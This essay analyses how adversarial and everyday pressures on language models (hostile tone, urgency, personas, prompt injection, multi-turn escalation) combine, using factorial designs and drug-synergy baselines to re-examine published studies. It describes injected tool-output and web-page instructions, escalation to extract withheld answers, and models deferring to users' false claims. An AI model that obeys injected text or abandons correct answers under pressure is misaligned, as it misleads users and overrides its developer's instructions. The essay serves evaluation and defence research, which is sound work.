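# How adversarial and contextual pressures on language models interact when combined

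## The pressures and the vocabulary for combining them

A language model works by continuing the text it receives. In a working product, that text comes from several sources: the company's standing instructions, the user's question, perhaps typed angrily, the conversation so far, and sometimes a web page fetched by software. Any of these can carry a pressure, which is a feature of the input or situation, adversarial or ordinary, that may push the model towards a failure.

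Researchers have mostly measured pressures one at a time, but deployed systems combine them. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* that a production prompt for writing code routinely includes an output format, an assigned role and some language about urgency or quality. Testing each pressure separately is enough to predict their combined effect if the separate effects add up, but misleading if they don't. So the question is whether models under combined pressure fail more often, about as often or less often than the sum of the separate effects predicts.

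### Four pressures

Tone is the manner of a request, and the two kinds that matter most here are hostility and urgency. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of a user who says they need to fix some code or their boss will fire them. The urgency doesn't change the bug. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides hostility into four parts that can be added separately before an unchanged exam question: demands for obedience, mild insults to the model's competence, approval that depends on compliance, and insistence that the user's version of reality is the only acceptable one. The last part also pushes the model to ignore conflicting evidence, which makes it close to an instruction, so tone and instruction are not always clearly separate.

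Role framing gives the model a character or an area of expertise, sets the exchange inside a story, or gives the user a status that affects what they may ask for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives a harmless example in which a user's request that the model speak like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The role alone changes what counts as an appropriate reply, and less innocent roles can work the same way.

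Injected retrieval content is an instruction inside material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or tool output. This technique is usually called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates it with an assistant that should report the next scheduled event but receives tool output containing planted text. The baseline model replies "ACCESS GRANTED", while a model with extra training ignores the planted text and reports the event.

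In escalation, a user starts with harmless requests or mild insistence and makes them stronger over several turns. The same OpenAI publication describes a maths tutor instructed to help without giving away the answer, and a pupil who asks for the answer outright. A more patient pupil could instead ask for a hint, then the first step, then the next, until they had the full solution, with each request asking for little more than the last.

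### How they reach the model together

All of this arrives as one sequence of text. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, write the input at turn T of a conversation as

P_T = [S; H; U_T; D_T]

where S is the system prompt (the standing instructions), H is the history of earlier user messages and model replies, U_T is the current user message and D_T is any retrieved text. The semicolons mean that the pieces stand end to end. Special markers separate the turns, and the whole is a good deal longer than what appears on the user's screen, as Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, explain. The history need not even be a true record, since OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. For an evaluator that is convenient, because a script can supply the earlier turns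 of an escalating conversation.

Role framing is often in S, tone in U_T, and injected content in D_T, while escalation builds through H into U_T. A travel company's assistant could meet all four at once, with only the injected content intended to manipulate it. Its system prompt makes it a cheerful concierge, the user is about to miss a connection, the last twelve turns have been an increasingly firm argument about a refund, and the hotel page it has just opened contains a line telling AI systems to recommend that hotel first.

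Developers try to manage this by ranking the sources in an instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted source. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, then tool, and its *Model Spec* gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both main kinds of attack in these terms. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and the paper describes it as a user's instruction overriding a higher-ranking one about safety. It describes a prompt injection as a tool's output overriding the user.

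A model has to learn this ranking, though, and can learn it badly. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on single-turn rule-following tasks. It scored 66% when the system prompt and the user agreed and 15% when they conflicted. Larger commercial models do far better. OpenAI reports that extra training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between system and user. But it isn't clear that any amount of this training would protect a model against insults or deadlines, because a hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and these are not instructions. A model could rank every instruction correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake because a user was shouting at it.

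The hotel example also shows why sorting pressures by whether an attacker is present works poorly. An and colleagues call their hostile phrasings attacks, but a user in a bad mood will write the same words with no plan behind them. Jadhav and colleagues studied only a format, a persona and some urgency, with no attacker. Intent mainly affects which combinations occur. An attacker can look for the worst combination and repeat it, while ordinary users produce combinations by accident, roughly as often as their circumstances lead to them.

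### Four kinds of failure

Harmful compliance occurs when a model carries out a request that it should have refused. Studies of attacks usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the test counts as a failure. Refusing a harmless request is the opposite mistake and has to be measured separately. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than models without one to follow harmful queries, and also more likely to refuse benign ones. A test of harmful compliance alone would have shown only that the models with personas were more permissive, and would have missed the additional refusals.

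Yielding to a false claim means giving up a correct answer, or endorsing a wrong one, because the user insists. An and colleagues measured it by adding a note to multiple-choice questions saying that the user believes a particular wrong answer. A second model then judged whether the reply gave in, and politeness alone did not count as giving in.

Following an injected instruction is often the easiest failure to score. In OpenAI's scheduling example, scoring only requires checking whether the planted phrase appears in the reply.

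Task error covers every case where the model gets the work wrong. Jadhav and colleagues used 164 short Python problems, each with about 764 hidden tests, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test.

These outcomes can change independently. In Jadhav and colleagues' data, urgent wording raised the average coding score of one model, GPT-4o-mini, from 76.6% to 80.2%. A study that measured only coding performance provides no evidence about whether urgency also makes the model more willing to help with something harmful, or the reverse.

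### Factors, cells and interactions

The vocabulary for studying several causes at once comes from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics. A factor is a pressure that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings it can take, such as absent and present. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor. A full factorial design runs every cell. *Process Improvement*, a chapter of NIST's engineering handbook, defines an interaction as a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

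A small experiment in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) has two factors with two levels each, hence four cells. The system prompt was either neutral or security-oriented, and so was the user's prompt. The outcome is recall, the share of the cases that a model ought to flag which it does flag, so higher is better. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with the differences worked out in percentage points:

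| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt | Effect of the user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 |
| Effect of the system prompt | +45.7 | +18.3 | |

A main effect is the change in the outcome when one factor changes, averaged over the levels of the others. The system prompt's main effect is the average of 45.7 and 18.3, or 32.0 points. The user prompt's main effect is the average of +14.6 and −12.8, or 0.9 points. The user's wording matters a lot in both rows, but in opposite directions, so someone who saw only the 0.9 would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

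The interaction measures that disagreement between the rows. Write y₀₀ for the cell with both factors at their first level, y₁₀ and y₀₁ for the cells with one factor changed, and y₁₁ for the cell with both changed. Then

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

which here is −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 points. Working down the columns gives the same number, 18.3 − 45.7. Some authors scale these quantities differently. NIST's glossary, for instance, codes the two levels as −1 and +1 and halves each main effect, so figures from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.

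The −27.4-point interaction is partly an artifact of the scale. Adding both separate gains to the starting value predicts a recall of 52.8 + 45.7 + 14.6 = 113.1%, but recall cannot exceed 100%, so at least 13 points of the interaction come from that limit. The limit does not explain why adding a second security prompt lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%. Simple addition is one of several rules for predicting a combined effect, and the choice of rule can determine whether a study finds an interaction at all.

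### Why single-pressure tests cannot find an interaction

Suppose an evaluator tests the model with no pressure, with hostile tone alone, and with an injected instruction alone. These tests measure y₀₀, y₁₀ and y₀₁, but the formula also includes y₁₁, the failure rate with both pressures present. Whatever the three measured rates are, y₁₁ could be anything from 0 to 100%. More questions in each test would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Strictly, the evaluator hasn't measured the main effects either, because a main effect is an average over the other factor's levels, and each pressure was tested only with the other absent.

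Jadhav and colleagues found a case where testing settings separately gave a misleading prediction of their combined effect. They tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems. Asking for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised that to 79.3%, and urgency alone also helped. Adding the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicts 85.4%, but the measured figure was 73.2%. Their headline result is this 12.2-point gap, which reflects the loss of the predicted improvement, since the combined prompt's score was almost the same as the plain prompt's. A team that adopted each setting based on its separate test would have expected a much better system but seen almost no change.

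The second factor can be the length of the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with personas refused more unsafe queries as the conversation went on, and their behaviour drifted towards that of models without personas. The persona's effect therefore depends on the conversation's length, and a test that stops after the first turn measures that effect near its largest.

### Eight pressures at once

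A realistic evaluation involves more than two pressures. The table splits the four broad pressures into eight that an evaluator could switch on or off, using the maths tutor as the setting. The tutor would fail by giving away the answer.

| Pressure | Where it enters | What "present" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | User message | The pupil calls the tutor useless |
| Urgency | User message | The homework is due in ten minutes |
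| Expert role | System prompt | The tutor is a distinguished algebraist |
| Fictional frame | User message | The lesson is a scene in a story |
| Claimed authority | User message | The pupil claims to be the teacher |
| Injected instruction | Retrieved text | A worksheet contains an order to print all solutions |
| Escalation | Conversation history | Earlier requests grew from a hint to whole steps |
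| Long prior context | Conversation history | Fifty exchanges on other exercises came first |

Eight pressures with two levels each give 2⁸ = 256 cells and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of pressures. Testing the pressures one at a time, plus a run with none, covers nine cells. The other 247 cells each combine at least two pressures, and the joint effects of all 28 pairs appear only in those cells.

In a full factorial design, every level of one factor must occur with every level of the others, so the levels need to be defined carefully before the experiment is run. Escalation requires some earlier turns, so "long prior context absent" has to mean a short history, not an empty one. Jadhav and colleagues note that each added constraint makes the prompt longer, so part of an apparent effect of combining pressures could be due to length. A separate factor for long context helps with this problem but does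 not remove it.

Two levels per pressure are also crude. Jadhav and colleagues used three levels of urgency: none, a moderate appeal for thoroughness, and a production outage with jobs at risk. If all eight pressures had three levels, the number of cells would rise to 3⁸ = 6,561. There would still be 28 pairs of pressures, but each pair would have nine combinations of levels to check instead of four.

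NIST advises against full factorial designs for five or more factors, which need at least 32 cells. That advice is for factories, where each run uses up material and machine time, whereas a short question to a language model costs very little. Eight factors with two levels each give 256 cells. On a set of 164 problems like Jadhav and colleagues', running every cell once takes 41,984 calls per model, which is affordable and about twice the 22,140 calls they made across five models. With three levels each, there are 6,561 cells, which take 1,076,004 calls per model before any repetition to average out randomness in the replies. A cell with fifty earlier exchanges or a live web search also costs far more per call than a short prompt. Evaluators with that many cells have to leave most of them out. One way to choose which to run is a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination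 of levels of any two factors, or any three, appears at least once.

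## What counts as more than the sum of the parts

After testing two pressures together, an evaluator needs to compare the failure rate with a no-interaction baseline, which is the rate that a stated rule predicts if the pressures don't interact. A rate above the baseline is compounding, and a rate below it is interference. Adding the pressures' separate effects is only one such rule, and other rules can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

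In an invented test, a model receives the same 100 harmful requests under four conditions. It complies with 2 of them under no pressure, 6 under a hostile tone, 20 under an assigned role and 30 under both. The compliance rates are p₀₀ = 0.02, p₁₀ = 0.06 (tone), p₀₁ = 0.20 (role) and p₁₁ = 0.30 (both).

### Four rules and their predictions

The simplest way to predict the combined effect is to add the percentage-point changes. The rate is 2% with no pressure, tone adds 4 points and role adds 18, so the predicted combined rate is 2 + 4 + 18 = 24%. This matches a count of requests in which, out of every 100, tone breaks 4 more and role breaks 18 different ones, so the two together break 22 more than no pressure does.

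But a request that would fail under either pressure alone can only fail once. Independent action, which pharmacologists call Bliss independence, accounts for the overlap expected by chance. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy*, on antiviral drugs, explains it as one drug stopping targets that the other misses. If one drug stops 50% of the targets and the other 60%, the pair should stop 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. The same formula applied to failures, 1 − (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁), gives 24.8%. That is slightly too high because it counts the failures that occur without any pressure twice. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* avoids this problem by measuring each drug's effect relative to an untreated control. Here that means dividing (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁) by 1 − p₀₀, which lowers the prediction to 23.3%.

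The third rule adds log-odds, as logistic regression does, which is the same as multiplying odds. Tone raises the odds of failure from 2:98 to 6:94, a factor of 3.13, and role raises them by a factor of 12.25. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives 0.78, or a failure rate of 43.9%. The rule assumes that the model has an underlying tendency to fail, that each pressure raises this tendency by a fixed amount, and that the failure rate follows it along an S-shaped curve. An increase that barely changes the rate near the bottom of the curve changes it a lot halfway up, so requests that don't fail under either pressure alone may fail under both.

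Finally, an evaluator can ask whether the combination beats the stronger single pressure, which here means beating 20%. Pharmacologists call this the highest single agent rule, and *CombPDX*, a framework for testing cancer drugs in combination, includes it among three popular reference models. Used as a prediction, the rule assumes complete overlap, meaning that role also breaks every request that tone breaks.

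| Rule | Predicted combined rate | Result | Verdict on the observed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀ | 24% | Compounding |
| Independent action | 1 − (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁)/(1 − p₀₀) | 23.3% | Compounding |
| Log-odds | odds₁₀ × odds₀₁ / odds₀₀, converted to a rate | 43.9% | Interference |
| Better single pressure | the larger of p₁₀ and p₀₁ | 20% | Compounding |

The same 30% therefore counts as compounding under three rules and interference under one. When both pressures raise the failure rate, the stronger single pressure always gives the lowest baseline and independent action the next lowest. Addition and log-odds both give higher baselines, but either can be the highest. In this example, a combined rate above 43.9% would count as compounding under every rule, and one below 20% would count as interference under every rule. Between those rates, the classification depends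 on the rule.

If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, and the 2 requests that fail without pressure also fail in the other cells, then tone and role separately break at most 24 different requests. At least 6 of the 30 therefore failed only when both were present, whatever the log-odds show. An evaluator can identify those requests by giving the model the same request in all four cells, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually gets only one of the combinations.

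### Interactions that disappear and interactions that don't

In the example, tone raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points without the role and by 10 with it. In log-odds, the increase is 1.14 without the role and 0.54 with it. The role therefore makes tone's effect larger in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. On some scale in between, tone's effect is the same with or without the role, so there is no interaction.

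This also happens with measures other than failure rates. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100 km drive in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14.

The classic treatment is *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Loftus took one set of invented recall scores from a memory experiment, in which forgetting looked faster in one condition than in the other, and drew four curves that might link the quality of a stored memory to the chance of recalling it. Under two of the curves, memories also faded faster in that condition. Under the third they faded equally fast in both, and under the fourth they faded faster in the other condition. On all four curves, a better stored memory is more likely to be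 recalled, and the recall scores alone give no reason to prefer one curve.

In a crossover, one pressure raises failures when a second is absent and lowers them when it is present, or the reverse. Rescaling can't make the two effects equal as long as it keeps higher rates higher, because the effects still have opposite signs. The recall figures for Gemini 3 Flash in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* are a crossover, since the user prompt's effect changed sign with the system prompt. Jadhav and colleagues' coding result may be one too. Their combined prompt scored below JSON alone, which makes the result a crossover if the persona, like the urgency, helped when used by itself.

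A crossover occurs when a factor's effect has opposite signs at the two levels of the other factor, which happens exactly when half the interaction is larger in size than the factor's main effect. This follows from formulas developed by the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s and set out in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026). The factor's effect is its main effect plus half the interaction at one level of the other factor, and its main effect minus half the interaction at the other. For tone and role, the main effects are 7 and 21 points and half the interaction is 3, so neither effect reverses. In the Gemini data, the main effects are 0.9 and 32.0 points and half the interaction is 13.7 in size, so the smaller effect reverses. This fits the argument in *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques,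 Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable.

Measured crossovers also need careful interpretation. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that sent smokers text messages meant to build their capability or opportunity to quit, both, or neither. After a month, 41% of those who got neither kind had stopped smoking, against 43% with either kind alone and 31% with both. The interaction was statistically significant, but the 2-point gain from each kind alone was not. If neither kind has any effect alone, the pattern is what Wagenmakers and colleagues call borderline, and if each does slight harm alone, a change of scale might remove the interaction. To establish a reversal, an experimenter has to show the rise and the fall separately, which takes more data than showing that they differ.

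Clear crossovers are rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed four as impossible to remove by rescaling. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a graph of an interaction that rescaling could remove, and only four recognised the problem. Papers on language models mostly report raw percentages, so they probably don't do much better.

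With three levels per factor, an interaction can remain under every rescaling even when neither factor's effect changes direction. Loftus gives an invented table with rows 1, 2 and 3 and columns a, b and c, in which the outcome rises with each later row or column. If the effects added up on some scale, then 3b > 2c and 2a > 1b would together imply 3a > 1c, because the contributions of row 2 and column b cancel. In his table the first two inequalities hold (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35), but 3a is 0.50 and 1c is 0.55, so no rescaling can make the effects additive. An evaluator can run this check with three degrees of urgency and three personas, but not with a design in which each factor is only "absent" or "present".

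### Floors and ceilings

The 100% limit that distorted the Gemini recall figures has a counterpart at 0%, and a pressure changes a failure rate less when the rate is close to either limit. If two pressures each add exactly 3 to the log-odds of failure in both a well-defended model and a poorly defended one, they do not interact in either model under the log-odds rule.

| Model | No pressure | Either pressure alone | Both | Prediction by addition |
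|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | 0.1% | 1.8% | 26.9% | 3.5% |
| Poorly defended | 73.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 123.3% |

Measured against addition, the well-defended model shows 23 points of compounding and the poorly defended one shows 23 points of interference. A researcher who compared them might conclude that safety training makes pressures compound, but the models differ only in where they started. Independent action avoids the ceiling problem because it cannot predict more than 100%. It does not fix the floor problem, since for the well-defended model it predicts 3.5%, the same as addition.

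The floor, where failure rates are close to zero, matters more in practice because developers train their models to refuse, and single pressures often produce almost no failures. Two techniques that never work alone in a small test may work a quarter of the time together because their combined pressure moves the model past the flat part of the curve. This result is just as dangerous for users, but it is weak evidence that the techniques interact in any special way. A floor can also hide a protective effect, because a test in which the model never fails can't show that a role makes it more cautious.

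Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that small differences are very hard to detect when performance is near 0% or 100%, so a finding that one pressure "had no effect" there shouldn't be the basis for claiming an interaction that no rescaling can remove.

Low rates also make the log-odds baseline unstable. If the true failure rate without pressure were 1% rather than 2%, the log-odds prediction for tone and role together would rise from 43.9% to 61.2%. If it were 4%, the prediction would fall to 27.7%, and the observed 30% would count as compounding under all four rules. Over the same range, the additive prediction would fall only from 25% to 22%. Two failures in 100 requests are compatible with any of these rates, and with no failures the log-odds are undefined, so the no-pressure condition may need the most runs.

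### The dispute in medical trials

Medical statisticians have argued about scales for decades, most sharply over factorial trials. The statistician Richard Peto promoted these trials in 1978 as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". In a well-known example, researchers gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. They could estimate the effect of streptokinase by comparing everyone who received it with everyone who didn't, regardless of aspirin. That comparison gives the effect of streptokinase by itself only if the two drugs don't interact on the scale used in the analysis.

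People who run such trials therefore have a reason to look for a scale without interactions, and many choose a ratio scale. In *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?*, White, Szubert and colleagues (2023) recommend a factorial design more strongly when investigators can identify a scale on which interaction is unlikely. They report that interactions tend to be less common in risk ratios and odds ratios than in risk differences.

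Suppose 20% of untreated patients die and each treatment halves the risk, so that 10% die with either treatment and 5% with both. The treatments don't interact on a ratio scale, because each halves the risk whether or not the other is given. They do interact on an absolute scale, because the first saves 10 lives per 100 patients and adding the second saves only 5 more. When both treatments work, having no interaction on one of these scales means there must be an interaction on the other, as Walter and Belo (2023) also point out in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

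*Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale*, by contrast, calls the absolute scale the most important and informative one, because clinicians and policymakers want to prevent as many deaths as possible and a constant risk ratio does not in itself benefit patients.

So far, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. White and colleagues want a scale on which effects stay stable across groups, which helps with prediction. Those who favor absolute risk are concerned with what to count when making a decision. Researchers can estimate a ratio from a trial and then convert it into deaths prevented for the patients at hand.

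Two papers disagree about which scale better reflects how causes work together. Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, cite the argument that interaction on the additive scale corresponds better to biological interaction. *Annual Research Review*, an article on how developmental disorders emerge, agrees that the additive scale suits public health but prefers the multiplicative scale for its own subject, in which early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later ones then act on it. I think the multiplicative scale is right for processes with stages and the additive scale is closer for causes that work by separate routes, but neither is right for causes in general.

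Tone and role illustrate the difference. Tone alone triples the failure rate, and role alone raises it tenfold. If a harmful reply requires the model first to accept the request as legitimate and then to answer it in full, and each pressure acts on one of those steps, the risk ratios multiply. Together, tone and role should then raise the failure rate thirtyfold, to 60%, which is twice the observed 30%. If they instead provide separate routes to failure, the predicted rate is 23.3%, which is lower than the observed rate.

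*Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interactions that have a biological or social cause from those that arise only from the choice of scale. Researchers who want to know whether treatments affect each other usually care about the first kind, but those who only need to assume no interaction for their analysis have to worry about both.

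Crossovers are much less disputed. White and colleagues say that if a treatment helps on its own but harms when combined with another, that is important to know, and only a factorial design could have uncovered it.

### Which baseline for which question

Addition is the natural choice for measuring expected harm, because harm depends on the number of failures. In 1,000 conversations that combine tone and role, the model in the example fails 300 times, 60 more than addition predicts. Hostile tone adds 100 failures per 1,000 conversations when the role is present and 40 when it is absent. A safety team that read "interference" in a logistic regression and decided that hostile users mattered less in role-play would be giving less weight to the setting where hostility causes more failures.

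When the goal is to understand mechanism, the baseline should follow from a hypothesis about how the pressures work. Independent action fits pressures that work by separate routes, while a log-odds baseline fits pressures that act on the same tendency. Pharmacologists also use Loewe additivity for drugs that act in the same way. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a paper on antibiotics, argues that this rule complements Bliss independence, with Loewe suited to drugs that share a target and Bliss to drugs with different targets.

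Loewe additivity compares doses and assumes that a drug cannot interact with itself. A second urgent sentence in a prompt is arguably a larger dose of the first, so an evaluator who treated the two as separate pressures could mistakenly find that urgency compounds with itself. Applying the rule properly would require measuring failures at several strengths of each pressure. Even then, many mechanisms could produce the same combined failure rate, so a claim about mechanism needs a crossover or some other kind of evidence.

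An attacker only needs to know whether adding tone to the role is worth the effort. The right comparison is therefore with the better single pressure, and the combination's 30% against 20% is a clear gain. This test is easy to pass, though, because two pressures that work independently will always pass it.

Attackers can also try more than once, so comparisons should use the same number of attempts for each strategy. If attempts succeed independently, two attempts with role have a 36% chance of at least one success, which is higher than for a single combined attempt but lower than the 51% for two combined attempts. One attempt with tone and another with role have a 24.8% chance. This is the uncorrected figure for independent action, which is correct here because the background risk applies to each attempt.

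Whichever rule researchers choose, they should name it. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, recount that drug researchers meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 agreed that a paper should claim "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy", never just synergy. Naming the rule may not be enough, because the formula can be wrong. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a study of two plant extracts, labels a formula as Bliss independence, but the formula adds the two effects and subtracts the control, which is simple addition. This mistake would change the prediction for tone and role by less than a point. For the antiviral drugs that stop 50% and 60% of their targets, it would give 110% instead of 80%.

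Printing all four failure rates solves most of this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever baseline they need. Researchers can also test how far a conclusion depends on the scale. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* reports an interaction without a crossover in response times, with almost identical results for means, logarithms and trimmed means. For a language model, researchers can similarly calculate the baseline by all four rules and report any that reverse the conclusion, as log-odds does for tone and role.

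## Factorial experiments on tone, role and wording

Only a few experiments on language models test every combination of several pressures. Most of them vary tone, an assigned role or the wording of the request, because a script can switch these on and off within one prompt. The results differ widely between models, and some of the reported interactions look different after simple arithmetic on the published tables.

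### Hostile phrasing under two system prompts

An and colleagues combined their four kinds of hostile phrasing with two system prompts, one that puts accuracy first and one that puts the user's satisfaction first. Each kind of phrasing was either absent or present, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations. Six models answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000 in English and Chinese. The researchers measured whether the answer was correct and whether the model gave in to a wrong answer that the user suggested, which the researchers call deference.

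For each model and outcome they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds = β₀ + β_S S + Σ β_k D_k + Σ β_Sk S D_k

S is −1 for the truth-oriented system prompt and +1 for the appeasing one, and D_k is −1 when the k-th kind of phrasing is absent and +1 when it is present. Adding a phrasing raises D_k by 2, which changes the log-odds by 2(β_k + β_Sk S). The table applies this formula to reality denial, the insistence that only the user's version of reality counts, with deference as the outcome.

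| Model | Main coefficient | Interaction with system prompt | Change in log-odds, truth-oriented prompt | Change in log-odds, appeasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.103 | −0.537 | +1.28 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 | +2.345 | −0.263 | +5.21 | +4.16 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.247 | −0.566 | +1.63 | −0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.627 | +0.036 | +1.18 | +1.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.609 | +0.138 | +0.94 | +1.49 |
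| Qwen3-8B | +0.793 | −0.143 | +1.87 | +1.30 |

Reality denial has a positive main coefficient in all six models. In GPT-5 it multiplies the odds of giving in by about 109, averaged over the two system prompts, and divides the odds of a correct answer by about 36. Part of the drop in correct answers could come from missing answers, because the study marks a reply with no recognisable option as wrong.

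In Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial multiplies the odds of giving in by 3.6 under the truth-oriented prompt but cuts them by more than half under the appeasing prompt. The main coefficient, 0.103, is not statistically significant and reveals neither effect. An and colleagues describe the appeasing prompt as suppressing the effect of some phrasings, but for reality denial the coefficients imply a reversal. The reversal is probably real. If all of Gemini's coefficients are about as precise as the significance marks suggest the best-measured ones are, the rise and the fall are each more than three standard errors from zero. Qwen3-Max shows the same pattern.

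All four kinds of hostile phrasing make Gemini less deferential under the appeasing prompt. The fitted coefficients imply that, with no hostile phrasing, switching from the truth-oriented to the appeasing prompt raises the log-odds of giving in by 3.98. With all four kinds present, the same switch lowers them by 1.63. This would be remarkable, because a prompt written to produce agreement would produce resistance whenever the user was hostile enough.

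But the regression can't really support it. It has ten coefficients for 32 cells and omits every interaction between the tone factors. It therefore treats the effects of insults, demands and threats to withdraw approval as additive in log-odds under each system prompt, and any prediction for all four tone factors together depends on that assumption. The study shows how the system prompt changes the effect of hostile phrasing, but not whether one kind of hostility compounds another. The experiment covered all 32 cells, so refitting the data with the six tone-by-tone pairs would answer that question. The published tables also omit the intercept β₀, so readers cannot turn the coefficients into failure rates and try other baselines.

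The effect of directive control, the demand for obedience, varies most across models. It raises the odds of a correct answer in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max and lowers them in GPT-5 and the three open Qwen3 models. It also makes the first two models defer less often and the other four defer more often, so an average over all six would not describe any of them. An and colleagues suggest that firm instructions make some commercial models stick more strictly to the task and the answer format.

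Whether the pressures interact also depends on which failure a study measures. For deference, the interactions between system prompt and phrasing in the open Qwen3 models are close to zero and rarely significant, so their effects are roughly additive in log-odds. For correctness, the same models show interactions. In Qwen3-14B, reality denial lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.31 under the truth-oriented prompt and by 1.61 under the appeasing one.

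### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

In the coding study by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored on average 7.6 points lower on combined prompts than the separate effects would predict, and GPT-4o scored 4.2 points lower. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored slightly above the prediction, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to combined constraints depends on model family, not size, and credit GPT-4.1's training in following instructions for the difference.

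The paper calls its measure a three-way interaction, which is misleading. In the usual sense, a three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for the separate effects and for every pair of factors. Jadhav and colleagues subtract only the separate effects:

deviation = Y_fpu − (Y₀ + Δ_f + Δ_p + Δ_u)

Y_fpu is the score with a format, a persona and urgency together, Y₀ is the score with a plain prompt, and each Δ is the change from adding one of the three to the plain prompt. The deviation therefore includes the format–persona, format–urgency and persona–urgency interactions, as well as any three-way interaction. An interaction between JSON and urgency could produce the deviation by itself.

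A more serious problem is the plain prompt itself. Each Δ is a single-pressure score minus Y₀, so the prediction simplifies to

Y_f + Y_p + Y_u − 2Y₀

The plain cell has a weight of −2 in each prediction. If its score happens to be 3 points too low, every prediction is 6 points too high, and every combination appears to fall 6 points short. Averaging the eight combinations for a model does not reduce this error, because they all share the same plain cell. For the same reason, the "8 out of 8" result for GPT-4o-mini is much weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be.

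The published averages, which give each model's mean score at every level of every factor, allow a rough check. Adding the main effects from these means gives an estimate of the plain cell's score that draws on all 27 cells.

| Model | Plain prompt, measured | Plain prompt, from main effects | Difference | Difference doubled | Reported mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 77.2% | −3.4 | −6.8 | −7.6 |
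| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 81.0% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 87.0% | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 89.5% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |

Most of the reported interaction in the two GPT-4o models comes from a low score on the plain prompt. If GPT-4o-mini had scored 77.2% on that prompt, its mean deviation would have been −0.8 points. The estimate includes the low plain-prompt score, which lowers it slightly, so that score may account for even more of the interaction.

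The plain prompt's low score might be chance. GPT-4o-mini's published odds ratio and scores are consistent with 18 problems lost and 8 gained between JSON alone and the worst combined prompt. That means 26 of 164 problems changed result, so a swing of a few points in a single cell would be unremarkable. Alternatively, the plain prompt might really be worse, because the model benefits from some extra guidance but gains little from more. JSON alone added 5.5 points and extreme urgency alone added 9.1, but the combined prompts mostly did not achieve the sum of both gains, which would then be a genuine interaction. Testing several paraphrases of the plain prompt would settle the question, but repeating the identical prompt would not, because the standard models always picked the most likely next word.

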